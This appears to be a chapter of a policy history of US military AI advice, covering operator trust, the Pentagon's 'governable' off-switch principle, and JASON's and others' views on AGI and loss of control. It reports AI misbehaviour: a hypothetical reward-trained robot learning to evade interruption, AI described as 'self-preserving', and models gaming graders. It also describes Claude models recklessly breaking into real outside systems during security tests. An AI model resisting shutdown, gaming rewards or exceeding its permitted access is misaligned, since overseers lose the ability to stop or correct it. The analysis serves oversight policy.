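### Six barriers to trust

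The Defense Science Board went further in its 2016 summer study, where it called trust "core" to the broader adoption of autonomy. It described six barriers:

1. **Different senses and reasoning.** A machine may use sensors that its human teammates lack and may reach a conclusion by a route no person would take. People therefore cannot judge its likely mistakes by imagining their own.
2. **Poor awareness of itself and its surroundings.** A drone may have ice on its wing or be receiving false GPS signals. If it cannot detect that it has left the conditions it was designed for, it cannot warn anyone.
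3. **Behavior that people cannot follow or correct.** Operators need to see what a machine is doing, anticipate its next action and intervene when it goes wrong. Investigators need a record of its reasons. The board called these qualities observability, predictability, directability and auditability.
4. **Conflicting goals.** In several airliner accidents of the 1990s, the crew was trying to stay on the approach path while the flight computer was trying to abandon the landing and climb. Each could be working correctly toward its own goal while undoing what the other did.
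5. **Slow interfaces.** Pointing and clicking through a screen takes time, and in an emergency the person and the machine may fail to coordinate before it matters.
6. **Learning.** A machine that changes with experience outgrows its operators' expectations as well as its original tests, so trust that was well calibrated in January may be wrong by June.

The fourth barrier is harder to remove than it looks, because even people on the same side can have different goals. *‘Human-AI Teaming’*, a review of a later National Academies study, gives the example of soldiers who must secure a position while pilots destroy a target there. The soldiers cannot succeed until the pilots do, and if the enemy has already left, both groups' goals change. The review quotes the Academies' committee's finding that "the true meaning of goal alignment is unclear".

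The Defense Science Board wanted machines designed so that people could easily tell whether the machines were working reliably and within their competence. It warned that both over-trust and under-trust would lead people to misuse them. This is close to a definition of calibrated trust. But the board also presented its recommendations as a way to build trust and speed up adoption, and it proposed demonstrations to build "warfighter trust". The press picked up this second message. The National Interest's *The Pentagon Worries That We Don't Trust Our Drones* accurately reported several of the barriers to trust that the board had identified, but its headline focused on people's reluctance.

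### Attention, workload and taking back control

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) is the best summary of the evidence on human operators. The Air Force Research Laboratory's human performance wing sponsored the study, which was done in 2021. The committee had nine months and reviewed existing research rather than running its own experiments.

It found that 30 years of research show that people are poor at monitoring complex automation. They often misunderstand what the system is doing, and interacting with it can add to their workload. They lose track of the situation, so they perform badly when they have to step in. Their manual skills also decline from lack of use. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defense center, had described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

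The National Academies committee expected these problems to continue with more capable AI. Better automation may make some of them worse. An operator whose system fails once a year instead of once a shift gets almost no practice at noticing a fault, diagnosing it and taking over, and has good reason to be paying attention to something else.

The committee also found that a system's accuracy affects how people decide, so they "cannot be viewed as independent adjudicators of AI recommendations". This undermines the usual argument that a human check multiplies safety. In the example with 41 false alarms, a crew that judges independently and catches 90 percent of them lets about four through. A crew with the same skill and authority to refuse lets about 29 through if the machine's confidence leads it to accept two-thirds of the alarms it would otherwise have rejected.

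The National Academies committee reported evidence that showing operators in real time what a system is doing can make up for much of the loss in performance when they take back control. But too much information would overload them, and the committee wanted research on what machine-learning systems should show operators and when. It concluded that a team of people and AI will not outperform either one alone unless the people can understand and predict the system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions from its output, and control it in time.

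The committee set out 57 research objectives, some of them 10 to 15 years away, and called them "fundamental prerequisites" for safely introducing AI into critical operations. Taken literally, that would put safe use in military command in the 2030s. The long list is unsurprising, since the Air Force had asked for research objectives. Whatever the timetable, the warning about independent judgment already applies to any officer who approves targets proposed by a machine.

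### The machine or its user

Critics can fairly argue that the language of trust shifted attention from the machine to its user. Trustworthiness is a property of the system that testers can examine, while trust is an attitude of the operator. Once officials describe a problem as a lack of trust, training and persuasion seem the natural remedies, and after an accident officials can say that the operator trusted the system too much. The reprimand recommended after the F-18 shootdown followed that reasoning.

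Research on military accidents supports much of this charge. Ding (2024) argued in *Machine Failing* that people do make errors, but that the way the military developed its software "set end-users up to fail". When developers hear from operators only during final testing, it is too late to change the basic design, and the interface is often confusing. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that interfaces contribute to over-reliance even among highly trained pilots. In April 2026, ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* called AI's brittleness and opacity design problems, "not operator problems". ARI argued that the conditions for real oversight are largely fixed once the military fields a system, and it wanted a certification process to expose design choices before the Pentagon awards a contract. ARI's argument concerns procurement and includes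 no new measurements of operator behavior, but it fits the Patriot case well.

Defenders of the 2016 study can reply that the Defense Science Board asked for better machines as well as more trusting people. All four qualities in the study's third barrier would have required changes to Patriot. An observable system would have shown the officer that his batteries were in automatic mode. A predictable one would have made it obvious that "ready" meant "fire". A directable one would have given crews more choices than a mode that Hawley described as mostly all-or-none. An auditable one would have recorded enough data for the 2005 task force to establish what went wrong.

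The reply fits the 2016 study's analysis better than its recommendations. The recommendation on engineering and design calls for self-monitoring, red teams and a framework for dividing tasks between people and machines, but it does not require program managers to show that operators can observe, predict or direct the resulting system. The reply also fits the 2012 memos poorly, because they asked for more trust without saying that some systems might deserve less.

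Better machines would not solve the user's side of the problem. Hawley came to think that the technology may be the easiest part to fix, and that preparing people to supervise it is harder. The 2012 task force's call for ways to measure trust could help, but a high score would not show whether the trust was deserved. Trainers could instead plant errors in some of the machine's advice and count how often crews accept bad advice and how often they reject good advice. The Patriot crews of 2003 might have done badly on this test despite very high trust scores.

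## The ability to detect unintended behavior and switch a system off

Operators need a way to stop a machine they have good reason to distrust. The Defense Innovation Board included this requirement, which it called "governable", among the five principles for military AI it recommended in October 2019. The Pentagon adopted all five in February 2020, after changing their wording.

### Fifteen months and five principles

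The Pentagon asked the board for principles in July 2018. The board held roundtables at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, consulted more than 100 experts and received almost 200 pages of public comments. Participants included Dario Amodei, then research director of OpenAI, and an organizer for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians, who would have to follow the principles, also "cross-examined" a draft, and the board used their comments to avoid "compromising mission effectiveness".

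The board started with 25 draft principles, according to Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check*. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* contains five:

- **Responsible:** people exercise appropriate judgment and remain responsible for developing and using AI, and for its outcomes.
- **Equitable:** the Pentagon takes deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would harm people.
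- **Traceable:** technical experts understand how the systems work and can audit their data and methods.
- **Reliable:** each system has a well-defined use, and engineers test it for that use throughout its life.
- **Governable:** systems can detect and avoid unintended harm, and a person or an automatic mechanism can stop one that misbehaves.

The last of these changed on the day of the vote, October 31. The draft called for an ability to "disengage or deactivate" a faulty system but did not specify who would do it. Danny Hillis, a computer scientist on the board, wanted it to state explicitly that a person could reliably deactivate every Pentagon AI system. He said that AI systems found tricky ways around his rules and that their behavior was sometimes "kind of self-preserving". Eric Schmidt, the chairman, proposed adding that either a person or an automatic mechanism could stop the system,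 Defense Daily (2019) reported. The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) record that discussion "swirled around the 'off switch question'" and was hampered by technical difficulties. Everyone then voted in favor, according to the minutes.

The compromise included the word "human" but did not meet Hillis's requirement, because under the wording "human or automated", a system that only another machine can stop would comply. Milo Medin, a board member from Google, defended automatic stops in Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?* (2019). He suggested using simple software with fixed rules to supervise the less predictable AI, or hardware that makes certain actions impossible. Early fighter planes, for example, had a mechanism that kept the machine gun from firing when a propeller blade was in the way, which no pilot could have timed by hand. Brookings' *Assessing ethical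 AI principles in defense* likewise concluded that the debate was about speed, since slowing a system down enough for people to intervene would often defeat its purpose.

### The failures the board expected

The Defense Innovation Board wrote in the supporting document for its *AI Principles* that AI systems will fail, and may do so in surprising ways. The causes it listed were enemy manipulation, influences that designers left out of their models, systems that modify themselves, and problems in how people and machines work together. The harm it wanted to prevent included injuries to people as well as damage to the Pentagon's own networks and operations.

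It also warned of a "flash war", by analogy with a flash crash, in which trading programs react to one another so quickly that prices collapse before people understand why. In May 2010 the Dow Jones index was at one point down about 9 percent and recovered most of the loss within minutes. The board feared that opposing military systems could react to each other in the same way, leaving leaders no time to find an "off-ramp". Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices pass a preset limit. The board suggested military equivalents: limits on the force a system may use, separation between AI cyber systems, and several layers of authorization. But unlike an exchange's circuit breaker, which halts all traders, a military one stops only one side, and its commanders may fear that the other side will use the pause to attack.

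A system that learns from rewards may also learn to avoid being interrupted. Suppose a warehouse robot earns a point for every crate it moves, and an operator pauses it whenever it rolls too close to a road. The robot earns nothing while paused, so it may learn to avoid the operator instead of the road. The Defense Innovation Board cited research on training methods that prevent this, but wrote that interrupting a learning system without spoiling what it learns is "no easy task".

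In a footnote, the board considered requiring the Pentagon to design AI systems that people can disable completely, but decided against it. The military already has weapons without AI that nobody can call back after a certain point, and the board thought a stricter rule for AI "could constrain the Department". The comparison is reasonable for a missile that flies toward one target for half an hour, but weaker for a system that runs for months and keeps learning. The board acknowledged in the same footnote that fears of AI systems learning to disobey commands were "not unreasonable".

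### What the Pentagon changed

The adopted text is in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, dated February 24, 2020. Every part of the "governable" principle differs at least slightly from the board's version.

| Board, October 2019 | Pentagon, February 2020 | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Systems "should be designed and engineered" | "The Department will design and engineer" | Turns advice into a commitment by a named organization |
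| "intended function" | "intended functions" | None |
| "detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption" | "detect and avoid unintended consequences" | Covers more, but gives testers less idea of what to look for |
| "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | "the ability to disengage or deactivate" | No longer says who or what stops the system |
| "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended behavior" | Same scope, but no mention of escalation |

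The Pentagon removed both "escalatory" and "human or automated". Neither deletion narrows the principle's literal meaning, because the board's "or other" already covered every kind of unintended behavior, and its "or automated" already allowed a system that no person could stop. Removing "human or automated" also brought the text close to the draft that Hillis had objected to.

The deletions matter more for what engineers will think to check. The word "escalatory" would have given a team building a border surveillance drone a reason to ask how the other country might react if the drone strayed. Without it, the team can meet the principle by testing for crashes and software errors. Neither version covers a drone that behaves as its designers intended but still alarms the other country.

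Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, gave the main public explanation for the changes. He attributed most of them to lawyers fitting the language to the department, and said the result kept "the spirit and intent" of the advice, according to Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020). Legal drafting plausibly explains "will design", but not why "escalatory" was removed. Shanahan also pointed out that the Pentagon had gone further than the board on traceability by requiring "relevant personnel", not only technical experts, to understand the systems.

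Klare (2020), in *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles*, took the principle to mean that human operators must be able to deactivate a system, which is more than the text says. Shanahan's own paraphrase, in PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*, was closer to the text. He said "there has to be a way" to deactivate a system.

The Pentagon also deleted a word elsewhere, which may matter as much. The board had made people responsible for the development, deployment, use and "outcomes" of AI, and the Pentagon dropped "outcomes". Michael McQuade, who presented the principles to the board, had told reporters that nobody could say "the machine screwed up, oh well". Under the adopted wording, an officer who followed every procedure could make that excuse slightly more easily.

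### Four conditions for stopping a system

An off switch is useful only if four conditions hold. A person or an automatic mechanism must notice the fault, judge it in time, and have a working channel to the system, and people must be able to manage without the system. If each condition holds 90 percent of the time and the conditions are independent, an attempt to stop the system will succeed about 66 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). In practice they are often not independent, because one event can cause two of them to fail.

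Jamming a drone's radio link stops its operator from learning about faults and from ordering it to stop, because both depend on the same link. The automatic return to base that the Defense Science Board favored in 2012 needs no link, but designers must choose how long the drone waits before turning back. A drone flying at 180 kilometers an hour covers 1.5 kilometers in 30 seconds and 30 kilometers in ten minutes. A 30-second wait would let an enemy send every drone home with a brief burst of jamming, while a ten-minute wait would give a drone that has mistaken a school for a barracks that long to attack it. A backup channel would help, but an enemy who learned to imitate the stop command could use it to switch off the whole fleet. Operators can usually do without the drone, but cutting its power over a city would make it crash. That is a good reason for the principle to mention disengaging,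 which can mean stopping one function while the rest of the machine keeps running.

Time is the main difficulty for a cyber defense tool that disconnects infected computers. Suppose it mistakes a routine software update for an attack and cuts off 50 computers a second. If staff need two minutes to notice and decide what to do, it will disconnect 6,000 computers. An automatic limit that pauses the tool after 200 disconnections would stop it in four seconds. But a real attack spreading at that speed would trigger the same limit, and an attacker who knew about the limit could trigger it on purpose. Staff would then have to decide whether to restart the tool, with little evidence of what had triggered the limit. They also need a connection that the tool cannot cut. Medin thought the Pentagon would face its hardest questions in cyber operations, where a system's reach is hard to limit and linked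 networks can have unexpected effects.

Stopping a fast system may not undo the damage it has done. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines stayed down until technicians repaired them by hand. An AI system acting alone did not cause this failure, but one used for cyber defense could do similar damage if it had the same access.

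Now suppose a headquarters uses an AI system to schedule 1,000 flights a day. The staff can reach it easily and have hours to think, but its mistakes look like ordinary plans. If it slightly underestimates fuel use, they may blame the weather for weeks before they find the fault. Even then, they may have too few planners to replace the system. If 12 planners remain and each can schedule 20 flights a day by hand, they can schedule only 240 in all. If the fault ruins 5 percent of the system's plans, the commander loses 50 flights a day by keeping it and 760 by switching it off, and so will sensibly keep it despite the known fault.

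An automatic stop can solve the problem of speed and part of the problem of jamming, but not the problem of dependence on the planning system. A power button would be enough for that system to satisfy both the board's and the Pentagon's wording of the principle, because neither requires a headquarters to be able to work without it. The remedies for dependence are mostly outside the software: spare planners, regular practice without the system, and an older version that staff can return to. They cost money every year but help only when the system isn't working, so they are easy to cut.

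### From the principle to requirements

Shanahan called devising the principles "the easy part". Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles* (2020) reported that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, expected them to affect work from data collection to testing. Shanahan's center hired an ethicist and began work on procurement guidance and technical safeguards.

In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense reaffirmed the five principles in a memo, and in June 2022 the Pentagon published its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, which assigned tasks to specific offices. CSET's *A Common Language for Responsible AI* described the principles alone as "not quite sufficient" to guide everything from development to operations. The Pentagon's plan called for a testing framework with real-time monitoring and measures of how confident a model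 is in its answers. These would help people notice faults, except when a model is confident and wrong. The plan set no general limit on how long a system may misbehave before someone or something stops it.

Critics had raised this objection from the start. The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) called the proposals hazy and said they gave little detail about the battlefield. Fortune's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) reported that Lucy Suchman, a scholar of military technology who had taken part in the board's consultations, worried about "ethics-washing" and about how many ways people could read the word "appropriate". CSIS's *AI Principles and the Challenge of Implementation* judged the principles good overall but hard to carry out.

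A measurable standard for the planning system or the cyber tool might require that staff can halt the system within five seconds in 99 of 100 attempts, including during an attack on the network, and that the unit can do 70 percent of its work without the system for three days. Testers would need about 300 attempts without a failure to support the 99 percent figure with 95 percent confidence. To test the 70 percent requirement, the unit would need to hold an exercise with the system switched off.

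The Pentagon has answered that details belong in tools and design rules for each kind of system. In November 2023 its AI office released a toolkit that guides project teams through questions about risk and ends with continuous monitoring. Using it was voluntary even before the Pentagon left the principles out of its January 2026 AI strategy. The 2023 directive on autonomous weapons is stricter and requires clear procedures for operators to activate and deactivate a weapon's functions. A weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request operator input. That rule would help with the jammed drone, but the directive exempts cyber tools and does not cover planning software.

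The Pentagon is right that no single shutdown time suits both a missile interceptor and a program that orders spare parts, but it could require every program to state its own. A reviewer could then ask why a cyber tool needs two minutes to stop, and a tester could check whether it stops within that time. Under the principle alone, a program manager can call a system governable without saying how quickly or under what conditions anyone can stop it.

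The United States sought international support for the idea through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in The Hague in February 2023. *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, by Vergun, covered the US endorsement for the Pentagon's news service. The declaration is not legally binding. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. The first version repeated the Pentagon's principle almost word for word, calling on states to design military AI that they could disengage or deactivate. The revised version of November 2023 calls for "appropriate safeguards" and gives deactivation only as an example. A government could therefore endorse the declaration and still field a system that nobody can switch off, as long as it considered its other safeguards appropriate.

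## General intelligence and loss of control

The Defense Innovation Board conceded in 2019 that fears of AI systems learning to disobey were "not unreasonable". JASON had been much more dismissive less than three years earlier, when the Pentagon asked it about artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can do most intellectual tasks people can do, rather than one narrow kind. Much of the public worry about AGI concerned loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions.

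### The Pentagon's questions to JASON

The office that sponsored the study wanted AGI. In its statement of work, it complained that existing robots worked only in narrow, well-specified settings, and it wanted a "science base" for machines that could handle unfamiliar ones. It asked JASON four questions.

| The office's question | JASON's answer |
|---|---|
| Have researchers made the breakthroughs a machine would need to acquire knowledge in a general way? | "Generally speaking, no." Progress was still specific to each field. |
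| Can machines reason and plan in large, uncertain settings? | In some, such as city driving, but not because anyone had built elements of general intelligence. |
| Do scientists understand social thinking well enough to build machines that users trust and that represent users' goals? | No on trust. Considerable potential on goals. |
| Given the concerns in a 2015 open letter on AI, can people verify that such machines will do what they want, with enough security and control? | Methods for checking them are immature. The Pentagon should help turn AI into a true engineering discipline. |

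Only the last question was about danger, and JASON treated it as a matter of the "ilities". JASON did not discuss a machine that works well but resists correction.

JASON's definition of AGI also combined two different properties, and JASON wrote as if they would arrive together. The first was the ability to do any intellectual task a person can, a phrase it took from Wikipedia, and the second was the ability to sustain long-term goals and intent. A program could translate, diagnose illness and write software on request without having any goals of its own, while a computer worm can pursue one goal for years without being able to do other tasks.

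JASON drew a sharper distinction between "autonomy" as freedom of will and "autonomy" as merely the ability to follow complicated rules, as in "automatic". It said existing military drones and robot ships had only the second kind and were "not even a small step" toward the first. JASON thought the Pentagon might be adding to the public's confusion by talking of "autonomous weapons".

### JASON's argument

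JASON wrote that most computer scientists considered the claimed "existential threats" from AI "at best uninformed". It had three main reasons:

- **Progress.** The recent successes were in specific tasks, and JASON saw no sign of a matching revolution in AGI.
- **Relevance.** The Pentagon's plans for keeping its technological lead called for fast learning systems, teams of people and machines, and networked weapons. None of these depended on AGI.
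- **Who was raising the alarm.** The warnings came from famous people such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, and were about a small research area that got more attention than its results deserved.

JASON concluded that AGI was at most a small part of what mattered to defense. It advised the Pentagon to keep its AGI research "modest" and to give significant support to AI that assists people.

The premise about progress was a fair description of 2016, and JASON supported it with the history of games. In 1997 a New York Times article had said that a computer victory over a human Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as real intelligence. A Google program won such a match in 2016 with neural networks and fast search, without any breakthrough in general reasoning. JASON concluded that such victories prove less than people expect. But in the same history, narrow methods kept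 succeeding at tasks that experts had thought required general intelligence, so the lack of a breakthrough was weak evidence of what machines would do next.

JASON printed a street scene with an accordion player and observed that no machine could discuss whether a passer-by would put money in the player's tip bag, but added that deep learning might be able to do so with a large enough collection of data on human activities. Engineers later built language models in roughly this way. JASON also warned that a stagnant field can revive, as neural networks had, but it was referring to a list of other methods, not to AGI.

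The premise about relevance concerns what the Pentagon could use, but a technology it has no use for could still endanger it. An army, for example, may have no use for a new virus and still need to prepare for one. An AGI built by a company or a foreign government would matter to defense even if no Pentagon plan called for it.

The weakest premise was the one about who was raising the alarm. In its own question, the sponsor referred to "many leading AI researchers" who had expressed concern in the open letter. The signers included Stuart Russell, Thomas Dietterich and Peter Norvig, all prominent AI researchers who had briefed JASON for this study. Russell spoke about the prospects for general intelligence.

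Two months before JASON's report, Russell had also disputed the claim that experts were unworried. Oren Etzioni, another computer scientist, had surveyed fellows of the main American AI society and found that most expected superintelligence to be more than 25 years away, if it came at all. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that the fellows' forecasts of when superintelligence would arrive did not show that they thought it safe.

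JASON's main authority was a Stanford panel that had considered the period up to 2030 and found no cause for concern that AI was "an imminent threat to humankind". One of the panel's members, William Press, also belonged to JASON, so the two opinions may not have been fully independent. JASON did not say who wrote its study.

Few people were claiming that the danger was imminent. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks, told Motherboard that he agreed with JASON about the near term and that autonomous weapons were the pressing issue (*Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*). The disagreement was about later decades, for which JASON had little evidence. A few months later, a Harvard study for the intelligence agencies' research office considered the longer term and called it "speculative but plausible" that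 general AI could threaten humanity's existence, according to The Washington Times (2017).

### The White House's hedge

Three months before JASON reported, the National Science and Technology Council, a White House committee of federal agencies including the Pentagon, made a similar forecast but drew a more cautious conclusion. In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the council judged that AGI was at least decades away and very unlikely within 20 years. It noted in a footnote that expert estimates ranged from 2030 to centuries away.

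The council described the feared scenario more fully than JASON did. A capable system might design a better one, and so on, until people could no longer understand or control the machines. The council thought current policy should be "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fear was justified. It said officials should deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems and fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

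The claim about identical policies holds for much of what agencies do. Better testing helps against both a faulty classifier and a dangerous AGI. It does not hold for research that matters mainly if systems become very capable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford had proposed four such topics to the White House, according to MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, a collection of excerpts by a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI:

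- supervising a system when people can check only a little of its work;
- making sure it has no reason to resist interruption;
- preventing it from earning its reward in ways nobody intended;
- having it learn what people want from their behavior.

The White House's advice allowed for this research. JASON recommended that the Pentagon advance the "ilities", qualities such as reliability and maintainability, which overlap with some of it. JASON made no recommendation specifically about controlling more general systems.

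Other researchers wanted to treat loss of control as a separate problem from AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, whose fellows Etzioni surveyed, told the White House that most researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence. It also called for a discipline of AI safety engineering, because systems already acted faster and on a larger scale than people could monitor. It suggested that the government consider limiting speed and scale in some settings. On this view, people could lose control of a quite ordinary system, whether or not AGI was likely.

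The White House also asked researchers how officials could recognize that AGI was approaching. According to MIRI, they suggested three kinds of milestone: a single system that handles many loosely defined tasks, such as a robot that cleans house as well as a person; one method that replaces several specialized ones; and solutions to specific problems, especially transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned in one task to others. President Obama also favored watching for benchmarks, and he expected any warning to come decades in advance. JASON did not give the Pentagon a similar list of milestones.

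### What three organizations asked of the NSCAI

In September 2020 three organizations that study AI risk wrote to the NSCAI while it was preparing its final report. The 15-page *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020), from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, made only one explicit request about AGI. It said that intelligence and national security agencies should give "particular attention" in their forecasts to AGI's possible arrival in the coming years or decades. To support this request, it cited an essay by Henry Kissinger in The Atlantic but no technical research.

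Their other safety requests covered all kinds of AI. They said a mismatch between a system's objectives and human goals was one way that power grids or nuclear command systems might fail. They wanted more federal money for safety research, rewards for staff who find flaws, and tests that account for unlikely failures with catastrophic results. They said reviewers should speed up testing only in "highly specific and atypical circumstances". They were worried by the commission's interim report, which had warned that "we must not allow technical hurdles to serve as excuses for inaction".

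Congress had told the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to consider how AI might evolve and how the government could manage it, so AGI was within the commission's remit. Yet none of the 16 chapters of its final report, published in March 2021, is about AGI. The commission's *Draft Final Report* (2021), circulated in January, had no chapter on AGI in its part on defense either. That part covered emerging threats, warfare, autonomous weapons, intelligence, staffing, justified confidence and democratic values.

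The commission agreed more with the three organizations' requests about safety in general, since it also wanted more testing and human authority over nuclear weapons. But the organizations asked for strict tests with rare exceptions, a firmer standard than the commission's "justified confidence".

These overlaps don't prove that the letter had any influence. The Defense Innovation Board had already made similar proposals, and in one case the organizations were endorsing the commission's own plan, for an expert panel on AI ethics. The letter contained no program for controlling AGI, so the commissioners could not have taken one from it. The organizations may have judged that a defense commission would take accidents and escalation more seriously than superintelligence.

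### AGI as a prize and a planning problem

AGI returned to official advice in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire it. The commission, which Congress created in 2000, defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every area of thought and better than the sharpest human minds at every task. Under the proposal, the government would give leading AI, cloud and data-center companies multiyear contracts, and the Pentagon would give their supplies its highest priority rating.

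The commission feared that China might develop AGI first. It did not explain in its recommendation how to keep such a system under control, although by its own definition the system would outthink the people supervising it. JASON had considered AGI too remote to matter much, while the commission considered it close enough to fund. Neither told the government what to do if researchers built AGI and it did not follow instructions.

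On July 31, 2025, Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill to create a Pentagon committee that would assess progress toward AGI, its risks and its military uses, according to congress.wiki's *Require the Secretary of Defense to establish the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee*. In the defense act for fiscal 2026, which became law that December, Congress renamed it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee but kept AGI in its instructions. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. The committee must forecast which technologies might lead to AGI, assess what rivals are doing, and write a policy for adopting and overseeing systems more advanced than any that exist, including ways to reduce the risks.

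The committee is close to what the three organizations asked for in 2020, with a legal deadline added. But its members are Pentagon officials rather than outside advisers, and they are not required to consult anyone without a stake in adopting the technology. The act required the Pentagon to set up the committee by April 1, 2026. It is unclear whether the department met that deadline. The committee must report to Congress by January 31, 2027, and dissolves at the end of that year, which leaves 11 months to act on the findings.

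Some analysts think AGI is the wrong thing to plan for. CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), published the day before Rounds introduced his bill, called AGI an arbitrary term without a clear definition and praised the White House for leaving it out of its AI plan. The criticism has merit, because a committee that waits for AGI may argue for years over whether it has arrived. It can avoid this by planning for particular abilities, such as breaking into networks or working for days without supervision, and asking whether people could stop a system that misused each one.

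### "Super intelligence" by order

In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" in official correspondence, websites, reports and job titles. The Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, and its website moved from AI.mil to SI.mil. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the White House presented the term as a sign of commitment to developing the technology quickly. The order does not change existing regulations.

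The order's use of "super intelligence" also does not mark a technical threshold, because the order has no test that some systems pass and others fail. Researchers use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that exceed human intelligence in general. Under the order, the term now applies equally to a program that filters an agency's junk mail and to the most capable model in the world.

JASON's complaint about "autonomy" applies even more strongly here. Officials who want to warn that a future system may exceed human control can no longer rely on the usual term, "super intelligence," because a reader who finds it in a Pentagon document cannot tell whether it refers to such a system or to a scheduling tool. Vincent found that the office had also removed most of its officials from its website, which listed only two positions by late November. This will make it harder for outsiders to learn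 who is responsible for controlling a given system.

### JASON's premises in late 2026

The premise about progress has proved wrong. A single commercial model can now write software, prove theorems, interpret photographs and finish work that would take a skilled person a day. Two of the White House's three milestones have largely been met, since one family of neural networks handles text, images, sound and code, and engineers routinely adapt one trained model to thousands of jobs. Whether this counts as AGI depends on the definition. Current systems mostly have the breadth, at least for work on a computer. JASON expected independent purpose to come with that breadth, but it is harder to find, because these systems mostly pursue goals that people give them.

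JASON was right that AI would serve the military mainly by assisting people, and much of the Pentagon's AI is used that way. But the assistants are now often general-purpose models, which JASON had not expected to matter.

The premise about who was raising the alarm has largely failed. In 2016 Bostrom's institute cited early work by Paul Christiano on supervising systems that people can check only in part. Christiano later helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback that most commercial models use. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He worries that developers reward models for high scores instead of real help, and that the models are learning to exploit the grading. His warning is a judgment rather than a measurement, but it comes from an informed expert.

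### Pace and risk

Misjudging the pace of progress is different from misjudging the risk. Let p be the chance that AGI arrives by a given date and q the chance that people lose control of it if it does. The chance of losing control of an AGI by that date is then p × q. The figures below are invented to show how p and q interact.

| Adviser's view | p | q | Chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
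| AGI is remote but dangerous | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| AGI is near and dangerous | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| AGI is near but easy to control | 90% | 0.5% | 0.45% |

JASON's evidence was almost entirely about p. An adviser who moves from the first row to either the second or the third was badly wrong about pace, and equally wrong in both cases. The risk in the second row is 18 times what that adviser supposed, but in the third it is slightly lower, so rapid progress alone does not prove Hawking and Musk right.

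The two parts are not fully independent. If AGI comes in 10 years instead of 40, researchers have 30 fewer years to learn how to control it, so an error about pace can also raise q. The formula also omits loss of control over systems that fall short of AGI, a risk the AI society had warned about in 2016.

Some evidence about loss of control comes from AI developers. Anthropic's "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026) examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that the models tried to conceal their actions.

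The models acted against their developer's intentions, but there is no sign that people had become unable to stop them, so these incidents were not a loss of control as defined here. They do show that JASON misidentified the source of the danger, which it associated with machines that form their own goals. These models did harm by pursuing an assigned goal too far.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best sceptical case in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They accept that AI is powerful but dispute that people will lose control of it, distinguishing what a system can do from the power people give it. They argue that a company would not let a system run important operations until it had proved reliable in minor ones, where a habit of taking orders too literally would soon show. They also point to safeguards that work whether or not a system shares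 human goals, such as narrow permissions, monitoring and automatic cutoffs.

Anthropic's cases partly support both sides. The sceptics can point out that the immediate cause was an ordinary mistake and that engineers know how to isolate a test network. But isolation was one of the safeguards the sceptics rely on, and it failed at a company that specializes in such risks. The models' recklessness also caused damage when their situation differed from the one the developer had described to them, and such a fault may not show up in minor tasks. The sceptics also assume that organizations will extend a system's power slowly, but a government that has ordered its agencies to speed up may not do so.

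Four incidents cannot determine q, and they support neither Christiano's three years nor the claim that ordinary safeguards will be enough. JASON could not have known q in 2017 either, but it could have recommended a modest amount of research on control in case the forecast was wrong, as the White House had suggested three months earlier. If AGI had stayed remote, the Pentagon would have lost a small part of its research budget.

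## Strategic risk from rivalry and from escalation

The commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024 feared above all that China would develop AGI first. Defense advisers have long had the same fear about AI in general. They use "strategic risk" to mean both this and the risk that AI will make war, or the use of nuclear weapons, more likely.

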